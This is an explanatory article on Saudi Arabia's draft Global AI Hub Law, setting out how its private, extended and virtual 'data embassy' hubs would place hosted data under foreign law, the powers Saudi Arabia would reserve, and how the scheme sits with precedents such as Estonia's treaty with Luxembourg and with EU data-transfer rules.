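# Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law and foreign "data embassies"

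## What is the draft law, and where did the idea of a data embassy come from?

The Global AI Hub Law is a proposed Saudi law under which some data centres in the kingdom would operate under the law of another country. The Communications, Space and Technology Commission (CST), which regulates telecommunications and data centres in Saudi Arabia, published the draft in April 2025. The law would let foreign governments run their own data centres on Saudi soil and let companies host data there under the law of a foreign state. The draft calls such a site a "hub". A hub may be a whole data centre or, as Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) explains, a physically isolated and clearly marked-off section of one. Hubs would be private, extended or virtual. The underlying idea is usually called a "data embassy".

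The draft law is not in force. *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, a country guide from the law firm CMS, still described it as not enacted in May 2026, and no later evidence shows otherwise. Any final text could differ from the draft.

### Whose law applies to stored data

Jurisdiction is a state's legal power to make rules, decide disputes and enforce its decisions. A state ordinarily has jurisdiction over everything on its territory, including servers, so a Saudi court can order a data centre in Riyadh to hand over a customer's files. The customer's home state may also have jurisdiction. If a German company stores its files in Riyadh, German courts can still give it orders about those files, and those orders can conflict with Saudi ones.

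Data sovereignty is a state's ability to apply its own law to data and decide who may access it. A government that moves its records to a foreign data centre risks losing some of that ability, because the host's police can reach the machines. Many governments have responded with data localisation laws, which require certain data to stay inside the country. Fawcett, Jhala and Osman, in *Diplomatic immunity for data*, give the example of a 2019 law in the United Arab Emirates that forbids storing or transferring health data abroad unless the authorities have made an exception.

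A data embassy addresses the same worry differently, by letting data leave the home country while that country's law continues to apply to them. It is a data centre, or part of one, that sits in one country but is governed at least partly by the law of another. The host country gives up particular powers and keeps the rest.

A host country can waive only its own claims. Clyde & Co present localisation rules as a central concern for businesses that might use a hub, but no Saudi statute can satisfy another country's legal requirement to store data inside its own borders. That country would have to accept a hub in Saudi Arabia as equivalent to a site at home.

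### The earlier data embassies

Estonia built the first data embassy. The country keeps no paper copies of its laws, its land registry or other key national records, according to *Diplomatic immunity for data* (2017) by Microsoft, which had worked on the project's pilot. In 2007 a series of cyberattacks took down 58 Estonian websites at once, including those of the government, most newspapers and several banks. Estonia lost no information, but the attacks gave considerable impetus to the idea of a site abroad, according to the Luxembourg government's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*. Estonia signed an agreement with Luxembourg in June 2017, and since 2018 a high-security data centre there has housed an extension of the Estonian government's cloud. According to e-Estonia's *Data Embassy*, the site can run the state's most critical services as well as store backups, so the government could keep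 working if its data centres at home went down.

The data embassy needed a new agreement because existing diplomatic law may not cover it. The 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations makes embassies inviolable, so the host's officials may not enter without consent, and it protects an embassy's archives wherever they are. But these protections apply to premises used for a diplomatic mission and to documents that belong to it. It is not obvious that they extend to a rented server room with no diplomats in it, holding a copy of the land registry. Ian Walden, a professor of communications law at Queen Mary University of London, told Microsoft that the convention could clearly be interpreted to cover a data embassy, but called its enforceability "somewhat doubtful". Laura Kask, then the chief legal officer in the Estonian government's information office, explained that Estonia did not want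 to be the first to test the question in court.

The preamble to the *Agreement between the Republic of Estonia and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg* describes the convention as "not sufficient" for hosting data and information systems. Under the agreement, no Luxembourg administrative, judicial, military or police official may enter the premises without the approval of Estonia's representative, though the agreement presumes approval in a fire or similar emergency. Estonia's equipment is immune from all legal process. The most relevant provision treats all the data that Estonia stores there as archives of the Republic of Estonia, so there is no need to decide whether they belong to an embassy. Disputes that the two states cannot settle by negotiation go to three arbitrators. Either state may leave the agreement on 24 months' notice.

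Under the agreement, Luxembourg promises not to use some of the powers it would otherwise have over the server room, but the room does not become Estonian territory. Estonia pays to lease the space, and Luxembourg law partly governs the agreement. Luxembourg's government calls such sites the sovereign territory of the country that owns the data, and *Saudi Arabia's Bold Move*, a short commentary on the Saudi draft by the law firm Ashurst, uses the same image, but nothing in the treaty text supports it. Ordinary embassies are not foreign soil either, and they rely on similar promises from the host country. The Saudi draft is also better understood as a set of such promises than as a grant of territory.

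Monaco followed Estonia's model in July 2021, also choosing Luxembourg. The principality covers about two square kilometres, and the Monaco government's *The Principality and the Grand Duchy Linked by a New Bilateral Agreement* (2021) explains that the territory is too small to keep a copy of its data safe from a natural disaster or a cyberattack. Luxembourg now hosts a duplicate of Monaco's government cloud, far enough away to meet a recommended distance of 120 kilometres between storage sites.

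By then, Bahrain had adopted the idea in a general statute, *Legislative Decree No. 56 of 2018* (2018), rather than in a treaty with one country. The decree's commercial aim is to encourage foreign parties to use, and invest in, cloud services from Bahraini data centres. The customer can be a foreign government or a private company. The customer's content falls under the laws and exclusive jurisdiction of the state where the customer is domiciled or was set up. That state's courts can order the cloud provider to disclose or preserve the content. The provider must then inform Bahrain's Attorney General, and the Bahraini authorities must enforce the order on request once it is final.

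However, the decree covers only foreign states and data centres that Bahrain's cabinet has designated. As of March 2020, more than a year after the decree was enacted, Fawcett and colleagues could report no designations, so it had not yet protected anyone's data. The cabinet can also remove a state or data centre from the list, in which case the protection lasts another 120 days.

### The Saudi version

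Saudi Arabia's finance minister, Mohammed Al-Jadaan, announced the kingdom's plan at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025. Merani (2025), in *Foreign data centres will be secure, promises Saudi minister*, reported his promise that data centres would be "fully protected, like embassies", and the economic reasoning behind it. AI infrastructure needs a lot of energy and land. Saudi Arabia has cheap solar power, ample government-owned land and, according to Al-Jadaan, fast licensing. The obstacle was European and American concern about sovereignty over data moved abroad. If a legal framework met that concern, foreign firms could use the kingdom's energy in Saudi Arabia and export the data, so the kingdom would not have to export the energy. Argaam's *Saudi Arabia aims to export data instead of oil* (2025) described the same ambition.

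The Saudi draft reverses the Estonian plan. Estonia wanted a safe place abroad for its own records so that its government could keep running in a crisis. Saudi Arabia wants to host data for many foreign states and companies, to attract investment. Estonia chose Luxembourg, a fellow member of the European Union whose officials it found easy to work with and whose data centres had high security ratings. Saudi Arabia has to win the trust of governments and firms that have not chosen it, which is presumably why the draft offers them so much in law.

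In this respect the draft is closer to Bahrain's statute, and its wording on virtual hubs is also very similar. According to Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with 'AI hub' law*, the draft would place the content of these hubs' customers under the "exclusive jurisdiction, responsibility and liability" of a foreign state's courts and authorities. The private hubs, which would require an agreement between two states, look more like Estonia's arrangement, so the draft seems to combine two existing models.

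CST published the text on 14 April 2025 and took comments until 14 May through Istitlaa, a government platform launched in 2021. Middle East AI News' *Saudi regulator opens consultation on Global AI Hub Law* (2025) describes Istitlaa as a platform where officials, companies and the public can comment on draft laws before their approval. In the announcement, CST (2025) put investment first, with a special focus on data centres and AI. The regulator also wanted to strengthen the kingdom's position as a global digital hub, support research and entrepreneurship, and enable "sovereign data centers" that would keep services running and extend data sovereignty across borders. The last of these aims reflects Estonia's original concern. The ten-page draft has a similar primary objective, but adds the condition that foreign governments and companies develop and adopt advanced technologies "for peaceful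 purposes and uses". Its other aims include using Saudi Arabia's location between three continents to widen access to technology.

The draft law barely mentions AI. Two law firms' commentaries, CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025) and O'Connell (2025), in *KSA*, report that the term appears only in the title and that the body refers to "advanced technologies". The CMS country guide adds that the draft does not regulate AI systems or model governance. The draft is about hosting, and its title mostly indicates which customers the kingdom hopes to attract.

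The draft still matters to AI rules, since it would affect which state's rules apply inside a hub. Nils Rauer, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, suggested that the European Union's AI Act and data protection regulation could apply in a hub in Saudi Arabia. Saudi Arabia is developing its own AI rules separately. DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy* (2026), an advisory firm's survey, describes a Responsible AI Policy that would sort AI systems by risk and require their registration. The Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority, a separate body from CST, consulted the public on that policy between April and June 2026.

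### Is it a first?

CMS said in a 2025 commentary that, subject to the final law, Saudi Arabia would be the first country in the G20 group of large economies with a comprehensive legal framework for sovereign data centres. Ashurst went further and called the draft the first legal framework to govern data embassies. That broader claim is wrong, because Bahrain legislated in 2018, and Estonia and Luxembourg had a working treaty before that.

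The narrower claim does not conflict with these precedents, as none of the four countries is in the G20, but it depends on the draft being enacted. By May 2025 the United Arab Emirates had made data embassy agreements with France and Italy, both G20 members, as Computer Weekly's *Data embassies and US embargo halt give Saudi AI hope* reported. These are bilateral deals rather than a general framework, so they do not contradict the claim, though the distinction is rather fine. In January 2026 the World Economic Forum announced the first phase of a shared framework for designing and governing such sites, according to Arab News' *'AI race is on'*, and being first will probably matter less the longer the Saudi law remains a draft.

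### What remains before it becomes law

There is little public record of the draft after the consultation. Digital Policy Alert's entry in a tracker of digital regulation, *Communications, Space, and Technology Commission closes consultation*, still showed the closing of comments on 14 May 2025 as the last step when checked in June 2026. *The Data Sovereignty Paradox*, an opinion piece published in June 2026 by Business Daily Africa (2026), described the draft as "currently under review" but named no official source. DGA Group's survey of July 2026 lists nine new Saudi instruments on AI and data, and the hub law is not among them. The omission is only weak evidence that the law had not been enacted, although a paper about the kingdom's drive to become a global AI hub would probably have mentioned it.

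As of early December 2026, there is no known revised text, approval, withdrawal or published set of consultation responses. The latest dated evidence on the draft's status is still from June and July. The lack of news could mean slow redrafting or fading interest, but there is no public evidence to show which.

To become law, the draft would need approval from the Council of Ministers (the Saudi cabinet) and a royal decree, the usual form for Saudi legislation. According to Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies*, the law would take effect sixty days after publication in the Official Gazette. Before any hub could open, the cabinet would still have to name a Competent Authority to administer the law, which CMS's commentary notes might be CST or the data and AI authority, or some other regulator. Saudi Arabia would also have to sign an agreement with at least one foreign state, or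 approve one as a source of law for virtual hubs, and Bahrain's decree stalled at the equivalent step.

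## How would the three kinds of hub work?

Saudi Arabia could bring a foreign state's law into a hub in two ways. It could sign a bilateral agreement with the state, which the draft then calls a Guest Country, or it could approve the state as a source of law, which would make it a Designated Foreign State. Private and Extended Hubs need a Guest Country, while Virtual Hubs need only a Designated Foreign State, and this explains much of the difference in what the hubs offer.

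The account below is based on published summaries of the ten-page draft, by law firms and others. A few of them quote its wording. The summaries agree on the outline but differ on some details, especially about the Extended Hub.

### Guest Countries and Designated Foreign States

Saudi Arabia would make promises directly to a Guest Country, which could protest as a treaty partner if Saudi Arabia broke them. Clyde & Co points out, however, that a Designated Foreign State does not necessarily need a bilateral agreement, so Saudi Arabia could apparently approve Brazilian law for Virtual Hubs without Brazil's signature. Saudi Arabia would then recognise Brazilian courts' authority, but only under a Saudi statute and a Saudi approval, both of which it could change.

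The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026) draws the same contrast in general terms. A treaty gives strong inviolability and diplomatic-style protection, but governments find treaties slow and difficult to conclude. A host country can act faster by passing a statute, as Bahrain did. The paper also reports that Bahrain now allows data in its cloud centres to remain under Swiss law, so Bahrain seems to have moved past the point where its decree stalled in 2020.

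The table sets out the three models. An Operator is the company that runs an Extended Hub, and a Service Provider is the company that runs a Virtual Hub.

| | Private Hub | Extended Hub | Virtual Hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles of the draft | 3 and 4 | 5 and 6 | 7 and 8 |
| Who runs it | The Guest Country | An approved Operator | An approved Service Provider incorporated in Saudi Arabia |
| Who may use it | The Guest Country only | The Operator and its subscribers | Customers from Designated Foreign States |
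| What it needs | A bilateral agreement | A bilateral agreement and an agreement with the Operator | Saudi approval of the provider, the hub and the foreign state |
| What foreign law covers | Data, systems and services in the hub | Hosted data and services | Customer Content |
| Immunities | Similar to diplomatic ones, as agreed | Unclear | None specified |
| Who answers for compliance | The Guest Country | The Operator, with a guarantee from the Guest Country | The Service Provider |

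### Private Hubs

A foreign government would run a Private Hub and be its only user. It could keep stored records, live applications and services there, all under its own law.

Pinsent Masons quotes the draft as offering "appropriate immunities and privileges for the staff, premises, communications, data and technology stack". (The technology stack is the hardware and software on which a service runs.) The list is broad, but "appropriate" is vague, and the bilateral agreement would determine how far each immunity went. Two Guest Countries could therefore end up with rather different protection. Singh (2025), in *Saudi Arabia Invites Global Feedback on Draft Global AI Hub Law*, expects data to be inviolable and appointed staff to have legal immunity. CMS adds that the privileges would have to be consistent with relevant international treaties.

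The Guest Country would be fully responsible for running the hub, according to Al Tamimi & Company's *Saudi Arabia Unveils Draft AI Law* (2025), a law firm's article-by-article summary. It would have to follow international law, keep its operations compatible with the draft law, and avoid compromising Saudi Arabia's infrastructure or digital goals. The condition about digital goals is vague enough that a government could fully obey its own law and still face a Saudi complaint. In return, Saudi Arabia would protect the site and provide the resources it needs, which O'Connell notes include connectivity. Saudi officials could enter only in an emergency.

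### Extended Hubs

In an Extended Hub, a company runs the site, but a foreign state still has to sign an agreement. The summaries disagree about whom the company would serve. O'Connell describes the Operator as hosting data for a Guest Country, and Singh suggests that the model suits governments that cannot run their own infrastructure. Clyde & Co describes an Operator that hosts for itself or its own subscribers. Clyde & Co's reading is probably right, because CST said in its announcement that the model targets major AI and cloud companies that would host their worldwide customers in the kingdom. A government could presumably still be one of those customers.

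Reed Smith reports that for an Extended Hub, the Operator and the Guest Country would each need an agreement with the Competent Authority, and the Operator would also need an arrangement with the Guest Country. An American cloud company could not open an Extended Hub under American law on its own, because the US government would also have to sign an agreement with the Competent Authority.

The Operator would manage the hub and be responsible for its operation, but the Guest Country would have to guarantee that the Operator complied with the relevant laws and with international best practice in data protection, cybersecurity and data centre services, according to Pinsent Masons. Such a guarantee would be unusual, because states normally punish companies for breaking the law rather than promise other states that the companies will obey it. A government that gave one would probably want rights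 to inspect the hub, and perhaps a promise from the Operator to cover any losses.

It is also unclear which immunities an Extended Hub would have. CMS finds that the draft implies privileges like those of a Private Hub but does not state them clearly. Al Tamimi & Company reports that the provisions on Private Hubs apply to Extended Hubs unless the parties agree otherwise, which would make full immunity the default. Singh calls the privileges "limited" and expects the bilateral agreement to provide them. Al Tamimi's summary follows the articles most closely, so its reading deserves some weight. Still, Saudi Arabia might well hesitate to exempt a commercial company's employees from its courts, and the agreements could give Operators much less immunity than the default.

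An Operator's activities outside the hub would remain under Saudi law unless Saudi Arabia specifically exempted them. For example, the hub agreement would not change the law that applied to the same company's sales office in Riyadh or to an ordinary data centre it ran for Saudi customers.

### Virtual Hubs

A Virtual Hub is a commercial hosting service run by a Saudi company. The Competent Authority would have to approve the Service Provider and, according to O'Connell, would also review each hub and the foreign states associated with it. Customers from several countries could share one hub, each under a different law.

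Foreign law would apply only to Customer Content, meaning the software, data, text, images, audio and video that a customer or its users store or process in the hub. An AI model that a customer ran there would presumably count, since it consists of software and data. Pinsent Masons explains that customers could choose only the law of a country where they are domiciled or incorporated. It is unclear which law would prevail for a company incorporated in one approved state and domiciled in another.

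The Virtual Hub could reach the most customers. A Private Hub serves one government, and an Extended Hub needs a government to sign first. Once Saudi Arabia had approved a state for a Virtual Hub, any organisation from that state could in principle become a customer under an ordinary commercial contract, even if its government had no interest in the scheme. The provider could then seek approval for more states and serve their companies from the same building.

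However, Virtual Hub customers would get the least diplomatic protection. CMS marks privileges as not applicable to these hubs. The provider is a Saudi company, its staff would have no special immunity, and its premises would not be inviolable. Customers would depend on Saudi Arabia continuing to respect the rule that foreign courts and authorities have exclusive jurisdiction over their content.

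A provider would also have a harder job than an ordinary hosting company. Clyde & Co reads the draft as requiring the provider to comply with the law of each customer's Designated Foreign State, so a hub with customers from twenty states might have to follow twenty sets of rules. Singh expects providers to need detailed records and to be ready for audits and enforcement requests from foreign authorities. Large cloud companies already do much of this work, but a small Saudi firm might find it expensive.

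### Orders from foreign courts

Suppose a French company keeps its files in a Virtual Hub and Saudi Arabia has approved France as a Designated Foreign State. A French court could order the Service Provider to produce, disclose or preserve the files. If the provider had no office or assets in France, the court would normally have little means of enforcing the order. Under the draft, Saudi authorities would help to enforce it once it was, in O'Connell's words, "final and executable", which presumably means that it could no longer be appealed and was ready to enforce. EnterpriseAM's *Sovereign AI data centers to land in the Kingdom*, a business news report, adds that this help would have to comply with Saudi law.

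The finality requirement could be a problem for orders to preserve evidence. Courts often issue these early in a case because someone might delete the files. If "final" means that all appeals have ended, Saudi help could come too late. The provider would still have a duty to obey the French court, but there might be nobody in Saudi Arabia to enforce the order.

These provisions benefit foreign governments as much as customers. A company that moved its data to a Virtual Hub would gain protection from most Saudi demands but would remain subject to its own country's courts. Al Tamimi & Company reports that the foreign state's authorities would have oversight, investigation and enforcement powers over the content. The word "exclusive" can bind only Saudi Arabia. If the Service Provider had an American parent company, for example, an American court could still make its own demands on the parent.

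### What would stay under Saudi law

A Private Hub with a generous bilateral agreement roughly fits Computer Weekly's description of the draft, in which foreign computer systems get embassy status and their operators answer only to the laws of their home nations. The description is wrong for a Virtual Hub, whose provider is a Saudi company, and it overstates an Operator's exemption from Saudi law.

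In a Virtual Hub, foreign law would govern who may see a patient's file, but Saudi law would presumably still cover the provider's incorporation, taxes and employment contracts, as well as the building's safety and electricity supply. EnterpriseAM describes a similar division for Extended Hubs, where the Operator would manage the hub in compliance with Saudi law and the Guest Country would oversee compliance with its own law on the data. Several law firms say only that the Guest Country's law applies. This is compatible with EnterpriseAM's account if the firms mean that it applies to the hosted data and services rather than to everything about the facility.

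In a Private Hub, foreign control would extend further, because the immunities could cover premises and staff. The hub would still depend on Saudi electricity and network connections. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, notes that a government that claims jurisdiction over a data centre does not necessarily gain control of its infrastructure or data. For instance, a dispute over the provider's electricity bill could make a customer's files unavailable even if a Saudi regulator had no right to read them.

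### An invented example: patient records

Norland is an imaginary country whose health ministry wants to keep a copy of the national patient records in Saudi Arabia.

With a Private Hub, Norland would sign a bilateral agreement and run the site itself, under its own law on medical confidentiality. If a patient sued over a missing record, a Norland court could order the ministry to preserve the files, and the ministry's technicians would do so without any Saudi involvement. A Saudi court could not demand the files if the agreement made the data inviolable. But Norland would have to pay for and staff a whole hub, which would make sense only if the records were very important or the ministry shared the site with other parts of the government.

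The ministry could instead rent space from a cloud company in an Extended Hub. Norland would still need an agreement with Saudi Arabia, and it would now have to guarantee the company's compliance, but it would not have to run the machines. If a technician misused records inside the hub, Norland's law would govern the data, though whether the technician was immune from Saudi courts would depend on the agreement. If the technician took a copy to the company's ordinary office, Saudi law would apply to what happened there. The ministry would also have to check which state was the hub's Guest Country. If the company had set up its hub under an agreement with France, French law would apply to the services instead of Norland's.

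A private hospital in Norland could use a Virtual Hub if Saudi Arabia had approved Norland as a Designated Foreign State, even if the two governments had never negotiated. The hospital would sign a contract with the Saudi provider, and Norland's law would govern its patient records. A Norland court could order the provider to preserve a record, and Saudi authorities would help if the provider refused and the order was final. Saudi courts would ordinarily have no authority over the records, although the draft makes an exception for content that could harm the kingdom or another state. The hospital could not use the hub if Norland required patient records to be kept in the country.

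### What the draft leaves for later

Many of the terms that matter most to a foreign government would appear only in its bilateral agreement. The World Economic Forum lists immunities, dispute resolution, access rights, data disclosure and commercial use among the points such an agreement must make clear. The Tony Blair Institute's *Digital Embassies and AI Sovereignty* (2026) adds liability and each side's responsibilities during a disruption. The summaries of the Saudi draft describe no standard dispute procedure or compensation rule, whereas Estonia's agreement with Luxembourg provides for arbitration. A Guest Country could negotiate a similar clause. A Virtual Hub customer would have no bilateral agreement to rely on, so any such protection would have to come from its contract, the final law or later regulations.

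Control of the encryption keys is also negotiable. The Tony Blair Institute advises governments not to delegate it to a host state or a provider. Someone who copied well-encrypted files from a hub could not read them without the key, regardless of the law. But encryption protects stored files better than files in use, because a computer normally has to decrypt data before working on it.

For Virtual Hubs, much would depend on the Competent Authority. Under Article 10, it would oversee the law, coordinate the agreements and recommend changing or ending them. O'Connell adds that it would keep a register of hubs and monitor their compliance with international security and privacy standards. The summaries do not say what criteria a foreign state or a Service Provider would have to meet for approval, or whether the register would be public.

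The cabinet would choose the authority that approves the hubs, and Pinsent Masons expects this to be a new body rather than an existing regulator. CMS notes that the Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority oversees the kingdom's Personal Data Protection Law. If the cabinet chose that authority instead, the same body would enforce Saudi data law and approve the hubs where foreign law applied in its place.

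## How much control would Saudi Arabia keep over foreign data?

Saudi Arabia would give up its everyday power to demand foreign data held in a hub. It would keep the power to enter some hubs in an emergency, act against content it considered harmful, and end a hub's legal status. Computer Weekly's report that the draft would "forbid the Saudi state from intruding" is therefore wrong. It is most accurate for a Private Hub, where data and premises could be inviolable, but Saudi officials could still enter in an emergency and the cabinet could end the arrangement.

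### The reserved powers

The summaries differ on what counts as an emergency. O'Connell describes access to Private Hubs as limited to critical threats such as fire or a national emergency, while Singh also lists floods and cybersecurity threats. Firefighters do not need to read files, and a foreign government can usually check whether there was a fire. But officials responding to a suspected cyberattack may want to examine the servers, and an outsider would struggle to judge whether the suspicion was genuine. Estonia's treaty with Luxembourg also has an exception for fires, so a narrow Saudi exception would not be unusual. A Guest Country that feared the wider reading could ask to have its own representative present at any entry and to ban the copying of data.

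The main power Saudi Arabia would keep over Virtual Hubs concerns their content. According to Pinsent Masons, Saudi authorities could "take action" under Saudi or international law if they reasonably considered that hosting or processing the content could be "a harmful act against the Kingdom or any other state" or interference in another state's internal affairs. They would not have to show that any harm had occurred. Suppose a French publisher used a Virtual Hub to host an article investigating a minister in a third country. Even if French law fully protected the article, the minister's government could complain of interference, and Saudi authorities could decide that the complaint was reasonable.

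The word "reasonably" suggests a standard that a court, presumably a Saudi one, could review. "Take action" is vaguer and could mean anything from asking for a file to be removed to seizing a server. CMS warns businesses that the authorities could intervene at any time if they thought an activity threatened national interests. Singh adds that the government could prohibit providers whose operations might disrupt public order.

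A general clause would apply to every type of hub. Pinsent Masons reports that, under this clause, nothing in the law is to be interpreted as prejudicing the kingdom's safety, national security, diplomatic relations or sovereignty. The clause would encourage a Saudi court to read the immunities narrowly in doubtful cases, though it would not create a separate power to search. National-security exceptions are common in trade and investment agreements, so one is to be expected here. Including diplomatic relations goes further, because a customer's protection could then depend on how strongly a Saudi ally objected to its content.

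The Council of Ministers or its delegate could terminate any agreement or cancel any approval to protect the kingdom's safety, national security and sovereignty. It could also do so if Saudi Arabia no longer had diplomatic relations with a Guest Country or, in O'Connell's account, with a Designated Foreign State. Saudi Arabia cut relations with Qatar in 2017 and restored them in 2021. In 2018 it expelled Canada's ambassador and froze new trade, calling Canada's criticism of the arrest of activists interference in its internal affairs. Relations with Canada never formally ended, so the diplomatic ground would not have applied, but the Council could have relied on sovereignty instead.

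### How long a customer would have to leave

The draft provides a migration period after termination, during which customers could move their data and services elsewhere. The usual figure is 120 days, but the summaries disagree about which hubs it covers:

| Summary | Private and Extended Hubs | Virtual Hubs |
|---|---|---|
| Al Tamimi & Company | The period in the bilateral agreement | 120 days |
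| Reed Smith | An agreed period or up to 120 days, depending on the type of hub | The same wording |
| Pinsent Masons | 120 days, or longer if the termination notice allows | The same |
| EnterpriseAM | 120 days for Guest Countries to retrieve data | Not mentioned |

Al Tamimi's version is probably right, since it follows the draft article by article and is compatible with Reed Smith's. It also explains why the hubs differ, because a Virtual Hub may have no bilateral agreement in which to set a period. Bahrain's decree likewise allows 120 days. A Guest Country could negotiate a longer period. Estonia's treaty, for example, requires 24 months' notice.

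Copying a small archive would take far less than 120 days. A customer with ten petabytes (ten million gigabytes) would need about 93 days to copy everything over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection running at full speed. A faster connection would shorten the copying, but a customer running live services or AI systems would also have to find equivalent computing capacity elsewhere, which could easily take longer than the copying.

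According to Pinsent Masons, the law's provisions continue to apply during the migration period. These presumably include the reserved powers as well as the protections, so a customer whose content caused the dispute could not count on 120 days without interference.

### What supporters expect from the law

Saudi law applies to everything in an ordinary Riyadh data centre from the start, so a company that needs servers near its Gulf customers would be better off under the draft, even with all the exceptions. Clyde & Co emphasises that multinationals could keep working within a familiar legal framework that fits their global policies. Jade Masri, an investment adviser in Dubai, told Computer Weekly that this would sharply cut the cost of risk and compliance for firms that would otherwise have to follow many countries' rules. In Morgan Lewis' *Practitioner Perspective* (2025), the lawyer Ksenia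 Andreeva called the model "an important alternative to traditional data localisation approaches", which can be expensive and burdensome.

A treaty could make the promises much firmer. Three partners at the law firm Baker Botts, writing in Bloomberg Law, argue that it should be legally binding and in force in the host's domestic law before any data move. It should exempt the premises and data from search, requisition, attachment and execution, and oblige the host to protect the site against intrusion. It should also protect data being moved out after termination and require binding arbitration of disputes. Investment protection treaties might also apply.

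International law gives the Guest Country some protection, because a state cannot use its domestic law to excuse a breach of a treaty. If Saudi Arabia agreed to two years' notice and the cabinet then closed a hub in a week, the Guest Country would have a good claim even if the Saudi statute allowed the closure. The kingdom would also have a commercial reason to keep its agreements, because seizing one government's records would frighten other customers.

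However, Saudi negotiators would probably try to write the draft's exceptions into each treaty. Arbitration also takes time, and while arbitrators could award compensation for a breach, they could not make copied records secret again. Most Virtual Hub customers would not have even this remedy, since their home state may have signed no treaty.

### Who would hold Saudi Arabia to its promises?

Viktor Mayer-Schönberger, a professor of internet governance at Oxford, doubts that legal drafting can settle the matter. In a CNBC interview reported in MEXC's *Saudi Arabia’s global ‘data embassy’ plan challenges traditional digital sovereignty* (2025), he said that host and guest would each need guarantees that the other would keep the agreement. "This will ultimately depend on the trust of the parties involved," he said. He argued that a data embassy would not have settled the American dispute over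 TikTok, because the United States would not have believed a Chinese promise to keep the data secure. On this view, data embassies are easiest to arrange between states that already trust each other and so need them least. Estonia, for example, chose a fellow EU member.

Stephen Beard, who arranges data centre deals for the property firm Knight Frank in Dubai, told Computer Weekly that the law was "optically a fantastic move" that should ease investors' concerns, but then asked, "Who decides the law in Saudi Arabia?" Formally, the king does, by royal decree on the cabinet's advice. The cabinet would also choose the Competent Authority and could end any hub agreement. No elected parliament could block a change to the law. Computer Weekly listed the lack of parliamentary process among the kingdom's attractions because it allows rapid digitisation, but it would also make the hub law easy to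 amend. Beard added that developers want a higher return to compensate for such risks, so doubt about the law would raise the cost of building even if nothing went wrong.

The kingdom's record on speech and surveillance makes these doubts more serious. Gassner and Schallhart reported in *Saudi-Arabiens digitale Abhängigkeit* (2023) that the government censors the internet and punishes statements as cybercrime if the royal family considers them oppositional. The Middle East Institute attributes the Saudi approach to data regulation largely to fear of external political influence after the Arab Spring. The draft law's exception for harmful content and interference seems to reflect the same fear.

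In 2021 Human Rights Watch and other groups urged Google to halt its plan for a cloud region in Saudi Arabia, partly because they feared the government could gain access to users' data. Google opened the region in 2023. The draft would address some of this criticism by removing most ordinary Saudi demands for hub content. But the government would keep the most discretion over political material, which is the critics' greatest concern.

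Legal promises also don't prevent covert access. In 2022 an American jury convicted a former Twitter employee of acting as a Saudi agent, in a case involving the private details of users who criticised the government. More recently, a British court ordered Saudi Arabia to pay £3 million to a dissident targeted with the Pegasus spyware. Neither case depended on a data centre in Saudi Arabia, so keeping data elsewhere doesn't fully protect it. But a host country has better opportunities than most other countries to recruit technicians or tamper with equipment.

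Nighat (2026), in *Data embassies*, an essay in Internet Policy Review, argues that data embassies risk becoming "sovereignty washing", with the form of sovereignty but not the substance. A state that uses one relies on legal jurisdiction instead of physical control. In Nighat's view, the arrangement fails if the treaty, the host's stability or the goodwill of the private companies that run the infrastructure fails. Saudi Arabia plans to rely on American chips, cloud platforms and software, so a guest state could escape Saudi jurisdiction and still depend on American firms.

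This is a good argument against assuming that a hub gives a government full independence, but a weaker one against using a hub at all, because most governments would depend on much the same suppliers at home. Estonia's data embassy also relied on private technology companies, as Nighat points out, but it still gave the country a protected copy of its records abroad. A hub can be useful as a backup without being fully sovereign. The criticism applies more strongly to a government that moved its only copy, or its live services, to Saudi Arabia.

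### Would EU law treat a hub as part of Europe?

Nils Rauer of Pinsent Masons suggested that EU rules could apply in a hub "without any complex implementation procedure". In one sense they already do, because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) binds a company established in the EU wherever its servers are. Whether the AI Act applies depends mostly on where a company markets an AI system or where people use its output, so the data centre's location matters little.

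But the GDPR also restricts transfers of personal data to countries outside the European Economic Area (EEA), and a Saudi statute cannot remove those restrictions. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, defined a transfer in guidelines it finalised in 2023. An organisation subject to the GDPR makes a transfer if it sends personal data, or makes them available, to a separate organisation in a country outside the EEA, even if the recipient must itself follow the GDPR. A Virtual Hub's provider would be a Saudi company in Saudi Arabia, so a French hospital that stored files with it would be making a transfer, even though French law governed the files.

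The hospital would then need a legal basis for the transfer. The simplest would be an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that a country's protection of personal data is essentially equivalent to the EU's. Saudi Arabia had no such decision in 2025. The GDPR allows the Commission to approve a territory or a specified sector within a country, so it could in principle approve the hubs alone. The Commission would have to consider the rule of law, human rights and the authorities' access to data, and the reserved powers would be an obvious difficulty.

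Otherwise the hospital could use the Commission's standard contractual clauses, in which the recipient promises to protect the data. Since the *Schrems II* judgment of the EU's Court of Justice in 2020, an exporter must also check whether the destination's law and practice would undermine those promises. The hub law could help with this check because it would limit ordinary Saudi demands. The hospital would still have to assess the exceptions, a complex procedure of the kind Rauer hoped to avoid.

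A Private Hub might not involve a transfer under the Board's test if, for example, a French ministry ran the site with its own staff, because there would be no separate recipient. The ministry would still have to keep the data secure, and the Board warns that local law may make some processing abroad too risky to be lawful. In an Extended Hub, whether there was a transfer would depend largely on whether the Operator used a separate Saudi subsidiary, which would count as a recipient. Other home-country rules would also apply. Ashurst, for example, asks how a bank's regulator would treat outsourcing a critical function to a data embassy.

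### When three states claim the same files

Suppose the hospital's provider is the Saudi subsidiary of an American cloud company. France has a claim because the hospital is French and the draft recognises French law. Saudi Arabia has a claim because the servers are on its territory and it has reserved some powers. The United States may also have one through the parent company.

These claims can all be legitimate at once. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* notes that international law recognises several grounds for jurisdiction, and that even territorial jurisdiction extends to conduct abroad with substantial effects inside a state. The American claim would rest mainly on the CLOUD Act of 2018, which requires a provider subject to US jurisdiction to obey a valid order for data in its possession, custody or control, wherever it stores the data. Whether the parent controlled the subsidiary's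 data would depend on how the group was organised.

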